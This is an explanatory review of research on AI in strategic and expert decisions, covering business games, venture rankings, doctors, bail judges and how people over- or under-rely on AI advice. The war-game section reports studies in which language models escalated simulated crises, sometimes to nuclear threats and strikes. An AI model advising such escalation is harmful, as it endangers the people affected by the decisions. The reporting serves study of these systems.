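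Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an older experiment that used a game based on the car industry, with real data on prices, sales and economic trends. The experiment ran from February to July 2024 and had 344 participants. Generative AI won more market share and made more profit than the human players, but responded poorly to unpredictable shocks. One of the researchers had founded the company that designed the game, and another worked there, so an independent test would be valuable.

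A strategy with high average profits can still be a bad one if a shock could destroy the company. For example, a strategy that earns 10% more than a rival's for nine years but bankrupts the firm in the tenth is worse than the rival's, even though it would win most games that ended before the shock.

Back Bay Battery has no live competitors, only programmed price pressure and news. According to *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), recent benchmarks show that leading models can write coherent business strategies but struggle to adapt as conditions change, respond to competitors and find a distinctive position in the market.

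### War games

In a war game, players take the roles of governments or commanders and respond to each other's moves. AI can do well against live opponents if the rules define a winner. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that in 2022 researchers demonstrated a system that played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, at a human level. But a simulated crisis between nuclear powers usually has no agreed winner, because a government that backs down may have avoided a war or made a later one more likely.

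Few studies have compared language models with human experts in such crises. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes one by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared models with national security experts in scenarios involving the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their choices.

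Most of the other work compares models with each other. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which models played eight countries over 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. All five models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. Another study found large differences between models. The small Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

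Newer models also differ from one another. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini all made nuclear threats, but they varied greatly in their willingness to use the weapons. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of random accidents built into the simulation rather than by choice. When models de-escalated, they became less aggressive but made no concessions. No people played the same crises, so the results cannot show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been.

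*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares AI models' actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. The governments' decisions had real consequences, unlike those of experts in a game. But nobody knows whether the governments chose well, and a model's training data may include accounts of every one of these disputes.

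Researchers can detect some errors in a war game even when they don't know which choice is right. Suppose they ask a model to choose between a blockade and negotiations, and describe the same crisis in two equivalent ways, 100 times each. The model chooses the blockade 70 times with one wording and 30 times with the other. It therefore chooses each option in 100 of the 200 runs, so whichever option is better, it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss.

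This kind of test can rule out an unreliable adviser, but a model that always recommends a first strike would pass. War games can also show whether a model obeys limits set by its commander or suggests options that the human players missed. Researchers cannot use them to rank people and models by how well they decide unless everyone first agrees on what counts as a good outcome.

### Does strategy need new theories?

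Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that no amount of testing on past or present cases will make a language model a strategist. Felin, who concludes that AI cannot do strategy, restates the argument in the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues. Felin and Holweg reason that a language model learns patterns from existing text, so it tends to reproduce the prevailing view. A valuable new strategy often contradicts that view, since rivals would already be following it if the evidence clearly supported it. The case for such a strategy has to come from a theory of why it would work, and the data that could confirm the theory may not exist until somebody acts on it.

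Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, when the Church tried Galileo. If asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have answered no, because most of its sources rejected the idea. Researchers in Zurich have since trained real models only on texts written before dates such as 1913 or 1946. Felin argues that these models, too, summarise the beliefs of their time and cannot reason usefully about what came next.

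The Galileo example compares the model with one of history's most original thinkers. Most scholars of 1633 would have given the same wrong answer, and companies rarely have anyone as original as Galileo to consult. In the debate, Karim Lakhani of Harvard similarly argues that AI should be compared with real human experts, who are often wrong. He cites a study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities. He also argues that most innovation recombines existing ideas, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of research into flight.

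Csaszar replies that people, too, have only past experience to learn from. In his view, AI does not need to think like a person to find new strategies. It can search far more combinations than people can, and software can have one model propose a plan, another attack it and a third play the competitors. Felin answers that nearly all combinations are useless, and that a machine without a theory cannot tell which are worth trying.

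The venture tournament does not settle the argument. The models had never seen those 30 projects and still judged them fairly well, which is evidence against the claim that they are useless for judging new ventures. But if a rule as crude as "gadgets beat apps" explains most of their accuracy, the projects were not new in the sense that matters to Felin. Csaszar and colleagues say that their results do not refute him.

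Felin has some evidence from real investments. A 2025 study by Bonelli found that venture capitalists who adopted tools such as machine learning invested more in companies resembling past successes and became less likely to back the unusual ventures that occasionally produce enormous returns. Suppose a familiar kind of startup has a 60% chance of doubling an investor's money, an unusual one has a 3% chance of multiplying it by 100, and the investor loses everything if the chosen startup fails. A tool designed to pick the likelier success will choose the familiar startup. That choice will usually succeed, but its expected return is 1.2 times the investment, compared with 3 times for the unusual one. Designing the tool to maximise expected return could fix this, provided it can recognise the 3% chance. Felin doubts that it can, because there are few past cases to learn from.

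### Ranking options and inventing them

In the tournament, people and models ranked options that others had devised, but strategists often have to come up with the options themselves. When a carmaker chooses between building a battery plant and signing a supply contract, a model might rank the two correctly even though an unlisted option, such as a joint venture, would be better than both. Mari Sako of Oxford argues in the same debate that the work starts even earlier, with framing the problem. The carmaker may be asking about batteries when it should be asking whether to keep making small cars.

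Most of the evidence about AI-written strategies comes from ratings. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found that evaluators rated business plans written with GPT-3.5 higher than entrepreneurs' own, by 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI plan would be rated higher than a random human one about 54% of the time. GPT-3.5's ratings of startups had a correlation of 0.52 with expert judges' ratings. As with intelligence reports, high ratings do not show which plans would have worked.

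The evidence on originality is less favourable to AI. Lakhani cites a 2024 study by Boussioux and colleagues, in which evaluators rated business ideas developed with AI as more valuable than those from a human crowd. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, cites the same study and several others as finding that the AI's ideas were less novel. Both findings can be true, since a modest improvement to a familiar product may be worth more than most original ideas.

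Csaszar argues that a machine can make up for mediocre judgement by considering a huge number of options, as chess programs do. A simple model shows when this works. If the true values of the options and the errors in judging them both follow bell curves, the option that comes top out of n is better than average by

r × m(n) standard deviations.

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true values, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for 10 options and 3.24 for 1,000. A strategist with an r of 0.45 who considers 10 options gains 0.69. A machine with an r of 0.3 that considers 1,000 options gains 0.97, more than the strategist despite its less accurate scores.

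The formula assumes that the machine judges unfamiliar options as accurately as familiar ones. If r drops to 0.1 for options unlike anything in its training data, a search through 1,000 of them gains only 0.32. Csaszar and Felin therefore disagree mainly about how far r falls as options become less familiar. Researchers could measure this drop by having models rank ventures that differ in how much they resemble earlier ones, then comparing the rankings with how the ventures turn out.

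### When rivals use the same model

A company may gain little from an excellent model if its competitors can buy the same one. The management scholar Jay Barney and his colleagues have argued that AI therefore cannot provide a lasting advantage. *Mean Articulation Machines* suggests that language models are strongest at strategic tasks that depend on well-established, widely available knowledge, which rivals are also likely to have.

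A model's advice can also get worse when competitors share the model. Suppose two firms can each enter one of two markets, worth $100 million and $80 million, and will split the value equally if they choose the same one. If both follow a model that ranks markets only by size, they will enter the larger market and earn $50 million each. If one had entered the smaller market instead, it would have earned $80 million and its rival $100 million. The model's estimates of market size are correct, but its advice is bad because it doesn't account for the other firm receiving the same advice.

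Companies that use different versions of a model may still all make the same bet. In the venture tournament, the rankings by most of the GPT-5 variants correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97. The best models' rankings correlated with those of the human investors at only about 0.2 to 0.58, and the investors agreed only modestly among themselves. Human disagreement lowers accuracy when one answer is right for everybody, but it can stop a whole industry from making the same bet.

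Errors are also more dangerous when organisations share them. If five firms decide independently and each has a 20% chance of a serious mistake, all five go wrong together about 0.03% of the time. If they all follow one model with the same error rate, all five go wrong together 20% of the time. A bank regulator or a defence ministry should worry about this even if the model would improve each organisation's own decisions.

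Science may offer a preview. James Evans of the University of Chicago reports in the debate that scientists who adopted AI tools received many more citations and their careers advanced faster, but the range of questions they studied shrank as they moved towards established areas with plenty of data.

Csaszar replies that the internet was also available to everyone, yet Amazon and Google built lasting advantages on it because they understood its possibilities sooner. Lakhani expects the gains to go to companies that learn fastest how to use AI. Csaszar and colleagues add that firms can compete through private data, better questions and faster action. The internet example shows that some firms can profit from a shared technology, but it leaves out the many firms that adopted the internet early and failed.

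As a rough check on its position, a company can ask the model for a recommendation twice, once with its confidential data and once with only what a competitor could know. If the answers are the same, the company should assume that its rivals can get the same advice.

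## What happens when a person works with an AI system

People often make decisions with help from an AI system. A judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail, for example, or a doctor asks a chatbot about a puzzling patient. In most experiments that have compared them, a person working with an AI system does worse than the system alone, even though the person can accept the system's answer whenever it is better.

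### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that a person does better with an AI system than alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. If a doctor alone is right in 70% of cases, a model alone in 80%, and the doctor using the model in 75%, there is augmentation but no synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that augmentation can be the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a judge must decide on bail, the court only needs to know whether the score helps the judge. A company that is free to let the machine decide also needs to know whether there is synergy, meaning that the person and the machine together do better than either alone, because otherwise the person is lowering accuracy or adding nothing to it.

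Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = J × (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

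The average g for augmentation was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. If performance follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time. The average for synergy was −0.23, so the combination did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The synergy figure varied a lot with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better at it.

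| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Forecasts, bail decisions and choices between strategies are mostly tasks with set options, and combining people and AI lowered performance on such tasks. The gain on creative tasks was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

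The last two rows show that people gained most from AI when it was better than they were at the task, with an average augmentation of 0.74. But on those tasks the AI would have done better without them. Employers therefore face an awkward choice between using AI to help people and letting it do the work alone.

### The 2026 update

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so it could classify or predict but not write an answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies. By 26 October 2026 their database contained 1,955 results from 420 papers. The average g was 0.53 for augmentation (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) and −0.35 for synergy (−0.52 to −0.18).

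The synergy figure looks worse than the one from 2024, but the two intervals overlap heavily, and the difference could easily be chance. The synergy figure is also based on much less evidence than the augmentation figure. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, came from studies that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people helped the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 54 experiments may differ systematically from the rest. When they removed eight outlying experiments, synergy rose to −0.20, still significantly below zero.

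The method of choosing the baseline also makes synergy look slightly worse than it is. Researchers use the same data to decide whether the person or the AI system is better and to make the comparison, so they will sometimes pick the one that was merely lucky. Suppose a person and an AI system are equally good, and each average comes from 50 independent measurements. The higher average will then overstate their ability by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too small to explain a loss of 0.35.

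As in 2024, people gained more from AI when the AI was better at the task than they were. AI alone clearly beat people alone on decision tasks, but the two performed about equally well on creative tasks. Gains from working with AI were smaller among crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, than among other participants. They were larger when the person and the AI did separate parts of the work and when the AI explained its answers. None of these comparisons establishes cause and effect, because the experiments differed in many ways at once.

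The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because about 93% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. They also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, and a gain in one does not substitute for a gain in another. Small experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method of estimating missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not consider this conclusive.

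AI agents also did nearly all the work in the 2026 study, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. They screened 15,495 records, read 2,403 papers and kept 420. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test. A second agent, built on a different company's model, checked its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

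Checks of this size could miss a fairly high error rate, because finding no mistakes in 30 papers is compatible with mistakes in up to about 10% of the full set. Wrongly excluded papers are even harder to detect. If the screening agent was wrong about 1% of the 13,092 records it rejected, the study lost about 130 papers, but a random sample of 30 rejected records would include none of them about three times in four. The 2024 study found the same pattern with an ordinary manual review, which makes the result more believable than these checks alone would.

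### The arithmetic of overriding

A person who is free to copy a better adviser can still do worse than the adviser. Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 100 cases.

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the machine | 20 |
| Only the person | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The machine alone gets 80 right and the person alone gets 70. If the person makes the final decision after seeing the machine's answer, the result depends on the 30 cases in which exactly one of them is right. Picking the right side in a share q of those cases gives a total of

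60 + 30q.

A person working with the machine gets more than its 80 out of 100 cases right only by picking the correct answer in more than two thirds of the cases where the two disagree. Someone who picks correctly in half of those cases gets 75, which is better than working alone but worse than leaving the decision to the machine. Someone who picks correctly in four fifths of them gets 84. Even perfect choices would give only 90, because the person and the machine are both wrong in the other 10 cases.

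The person can over-rely on the machine, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the person rejects the machine in 2 of the 20 cases where only the machine is right, and in 6 of the 10 where only the person is right. With the 60 cases where both are right, the total correct is 60 + 18 + 6 = 84. The person's eight overrides gained six cases and lost two. The person does better than the machine alone whenever more than half of such overrides are correct.

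In this example, when the person and the machine disagree and one of them is right, the machine is right twice as often. An override made for no particular reason therefore has only a one in three chance of being right. To do better, the person needs some way to identify the less common disagreements in which they are right.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper describes an experiment that shows how much this ability varies. One research team used the same design for several tasks. Participants saw an item and the AI's prediction, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on items of that type.

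| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The published figures don't include how often people and the AI were right about the same items, so these rough estimates assume that their errors were independent. When the two disagreed about hotel reviews, people needed to pick the right side 69% of the time to beat the AI, and they did so about 60% of the time. When they disagreed about birds, people needed to pick the right side 61% of the time to beat their own unaided score, and they did so about 86% of the time.

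Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Habit could also explain part of the pattern. If people kept their own answer in three quarters of disagreements, whoever was right, they would get 72.5 right in the example with 100 cases, 7.5 fewer than the machine alone. If the person got 80 right alone and the machine 70, the same habit would give 77.5, only 2.5 fewer than the person alone. Habit alone can never produce a better result than the better of the two, so the participants who classified birds must have recognised many of the AI's mistakes.

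#### Averaging instead of choosing

When both sides give probabilities, nobody has to pick a side, because a formula can average the two. For any question,

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (gap between the forecasts)² / 4.

Averaging two forecasts therefore beats the better forecaster only if the forecasters disagree enough to offset the difference in their accuracy. If the machine has a Brier score of 0.12 and the person 0.15, averaging beats the machine only if the typical gap between their forecasts is above about 24 percentage points. So adding a weaker forecaster can help or hurt. Analysts' forecasts improved the machine's share-price forecasts in Cao and colleagues' study, but in the venture tournament, adding the best investor's ranking to the best model's made it less accurate.

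Either method helps less when the person and the model make the same errors. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models assume recent trends in share prices will continue, although individual shares tend to reverse direction. People make a similar mistake, so an investor who expects a rising share to keep rising may ask a model for a second opinion and get the same error back. The models were also too optimistic, and their ranges for future returns were too narrow, so their apparent certainty would not help the investor notice the error.

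### Following wrong answers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School measured over-reliance by giving people a faulty assistant. In Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people across three experiments answered seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

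In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

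| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and correct | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the assistant were also more confident (77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

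Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when a person adopts an AI's answer as their own without examining it. In a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one part of the task while the person still directs the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision without the person noticing. Shaw adds that human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts people to question their advice.

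The 80% figure probably overstates how much the assistant misled people. Its wrong answers were ones that most people find tempting anyway, and people working alone answered wrongly more than half the time, so some participants who followed the assistant would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

In the same results, people also often relied on the assistant too little. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise to only about 67% (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5), mainly because they would often not consult it. By the same calculation, access to an assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible, but the danger is that people followed the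 assistant almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

Time pressure made little difference to this pattern. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Among participants who consulted the assistant at least twice, those with the time limit got 71% right when the assistant was correct and 12% when it was wrong. Those without the limit got 80% and 20%.

In the third experiment, incentives and feedback reduced over-reliance on the assistant but did not eliminate it. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group. But they were still much less accurate with a faulty assistant (45.5%) than on a puzzle they had to solve alone (64.2%).

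In the first experiment, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow it. These are correlations, so they do not show that teaching people to distrust AI would make them more accurate, and doing so might only make them ignore more of its correct answers.

### Rejecting right answers

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to use an algorithm. Shaw and Nave cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence that people's willingness to take algorithmic advice changes after they see an algorithm fail. "Algorithm appreciation" is Logg and colleagues' term for the opposite tendency, which is to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm.

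The same person can show both tendencies, trusting a system too much at first and abandoning it after one memorable mistake. The third experiment partly tested whether mistakes have this effect. Participants who received feedback could see that the assistant was often wrong, so aversion should have made them reject its correct answers too. Instead they followed 92% of its correct answers, compared with 88% in the control group. But participants could check each answer by working out the puzzle. A manager cannot check a five-year sales forecast that way, and so has less evidence for deciding which advice to reject.

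### Doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American doctors in late 2023. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six difficult cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Graders, who did not know which group each doctor was in, awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

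The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, with a wide interval of 2 to 30.

The trial may overstate how much of the model's advantage was lost when doctors used it, because the "GPT-4 alone" results also depended on human help. The researchers had developed the prompt through repeated testing, and a doctor on the team entered it with the whole case. The doctors in the trial wrote their own questions, and 29 of the 50 used such models less than once a month, had tried one only once, or had never used one. The scoring may also have favoured the model because it rewards complete lists of evidence, which a model can write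 in seconds and a doctor with ten minutes per case may cut short.

The doctors may have ignored good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists this among the possible explanations, along with poor prompts and doctors' attachment to their first diagnosis. The trial tested none of these explanations. It recorded that the doctors used the model, but not how often they saw a correct suggestion and rejected it.

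A trial in which doctors had to choose how to manage a patient's care had better results. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that 92 doctors worked through five cases, and half of the doctors used GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), and the doctors who used it took about two minutes longer per case. The review warns that differences in the tasks, the information or the scoring could explain why this trial found a benefit and the diagnosis trial did not. The extra time could also explain the benefit, since doctors who spend longer on a case may write fuller answers with or without AI.

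Goh and colleagues do not recommend letting the model diagnose patients without a doctor. The model was given summaries written by clinicians who had already interviewed and examined the patients and decided which facts mattered. A model that is excellent at interpreting such summaries may do much worse when it has to gather and select the facts itself.

### Managers and investors

Goh and colleagues suggest training people to write better prompts, but an experiment by the Boston Consulting Group suggests that a short course may not help. McGlauflin (2023) reports in Fortune that people who used ChatGPT did worse on a business problem-solving exercise, and that the decline was larger among those who had received 30 minutes of training on prompts and the model's limitations. The consultancy attributed the larger decline to overconfidence caused by the training. People who have been warned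 about a tool's weaknesses may believe they can now spot them.

Supervision looks more useful in Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for stock recommendations and found recurring mistakes, including misunderstood financial concepts, invented or outdated information, and errors carried from one step of the reasoning to the next. With proper guidance and supervision, the models could outperform the market. Many of these mistakes are easier to catch than a bad prediction. A supervisor who sees that a model has used last year's profits can correct the figure without knowing whether the share price will rise. But beating the market is a noisy measure of skill, so the result is better evidence that models make correctable mistakes than that a supervised model will keep making money.

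### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Grove and Meehl advised clinicians to overrule a formula only when they saw a very clear exception, but knew of no study that had tested how good such exceptions were. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, which they could overrule.

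A judge may overrule the algorithm because the judge has a different view of who is dangerous or because the judge prefers to release more people or fewer. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, the researchers asked how many of the 70% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

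As in the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers again used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimate of 14% if judges released everyone in that group. The method requires an assumption about how the trend continues, but the results were similar when the researchers extended it in other ways or calculated a range instead.

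Overruling the algorithm increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Different aims are unlikely to explain the other judges' decisions. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. A judge may still have had some goal that none of these checks would reveal.

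The findings support Grove and Meehl's general advice, but they also show that real exceptions exist and that some people can recognise them. Forbidding all overrides would have improved the decisions of most of these judges but worsened those of the best.

#### Why judges follow or overrule

Judges may accept a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail judges who received recommendations only in certain cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released person commits a crime, a judge who released them against the algorithm's advice may expect more blame than a judge who followed it.

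*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found a similar effect before elections. Judges facing election soon became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions noticeably more accurate.

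### What people knew that the system did not

In Angelova and colleagues' 2023 study, skilled and unskilled judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, although the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference in skill seems to have come from information that the algorithm did not use.

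In a survey, the skilled judges reported giving far more weight than unskilled judges to a defendant's mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources, and far less to demographic factors such as race. Court records fit these answers. The skilled judges were much more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release, so they may have been preventing misconduct as well as predicting it. Unskilled judges were more likely to set money bail, which can keep low-risk defendants in jail because they are poor and release high-risk defendants who can pay.

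The unskilled judges also misused facts available to everyone. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little weight to court staff's warnings about aggravating factors, which predicted more. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more of the other low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not measurably fall.

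The researchers then trained a new algorithm to predict each group's release decisions from the facts on file. The unskilled judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, just as many forecasters do worse than a statistical model of their own habits. What these judges added to the facts on file was mostly noise. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests they added real information.

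People can also notice that a score is wrong without knowing why. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (abstract on Talking Machines) studied a tool for screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, which had shown some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. Call workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, presumably because they compared it with other information about the family or the call. This setting is more favourable than the puzzle experiments because the workers had their own evidence to check the tool's score against.

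Every bail judge had extra information from seeing the defendant, but most used it badly. To find its skilled judges, a court has to record each override and compare the outcomes with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Counting overrides is not enough, because skilled judges and the others overruled the algorithm at similar rates.

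## Dividing the work and checking the output

Most of the bail judges who could overrule an algorithm at will did worse than the algorithm alone. An organisation can limit that freedom by deciding who judges first, which cases or parts of a case go to the machine, and whether a formula combines the answers. It can also have someone check the output before it takes effect.

### The person judges first

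An analyst studies the case, records a probability, sees the machine's probability and then records a final one. After a few hundred cases with known outcomes, the organisation can compare the accuracy of the three sets of probabilities. If the analyst's final probabilities are less accurate than the machine's, the analyst is overruling the machine too often or for bad reasons.

Asking for the analyst's answer before showing the AI's advice also preserves admissions of ignorance, which advice tends to suppress. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult a language model almost stopped admitting ignorance, although its advice was usually wrong. They answered more questions than people without the model but were right less often. Paying people for accuracy made them consult and follow the model less, but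 they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without access to it. A form that asks for a judgement before the advice appears, with "don't know" as an option, at least records what the analyst did not know.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which making people decide before they saw an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Deciding first does not make people good at using the advice, however. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They gave a probability, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and then revised their probability. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

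Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. The average shift would take someone from 50% to 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right, and from 50% to 69% when it was wrong. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the model's, so the experiment cannot show how they would have done without that step.

### The machine drafts and the person reviews

Reviewing a draft is usually quicker than writing one, but the reviewer sees a finished answer before forming a view. Reviewers can also miss what a draft leaves out. Suppose a draft on a supplier's finances lists six risks and omits a lawsuit. A reviewer who finds all six accurate may approve the draft. Writing a list of likely risks before reading it would give the reviewer a chance of noticing the omission.

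In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave reviewers plenty of time. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to assess GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final accuracy was 73% to 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

Ten other people researched the same questions without AI and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 reviewers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but this suggests that the drafts brought both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own accuracy.

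Their own research also made reviewers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and a reviewer who confirms those may take them as support for the conclusion. The effect persisted among later recruits, who earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer. Half of the reviewers also received a GPT-4-written list of things to look up. The list did not improve their accuracy, perhaps because many of its suggestions were not useful. Experts thought only about 40% were likely to be.

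### Separate subtasks

Dividing a task between a person and a machine, instead of having both do all of it, was associated with larger gains in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

One option is for the machine to find the evidence and the person to reach the conclusion. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this with a system that checks whether sentences written by AI are accurate. It breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers showed ten groups of human raters different parts of this output. On the sentences where the system's confidence was lowest, search results and quotations alone helped raters when the system was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence level relied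 on the system too much.

This result seems to conflict with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. Both can be true if explanations make right and wrong answers alike more persuasive. That would raise average accuracy when the AI is usually right and lower it on hard cases where the AI is often wrong. Jain and colleagues cite studies finding that contrastive explanations, which set out the case for and against an answer, reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

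As the raters gained practice, showing them only evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. An organisation should therefore repeat its own test every few months.

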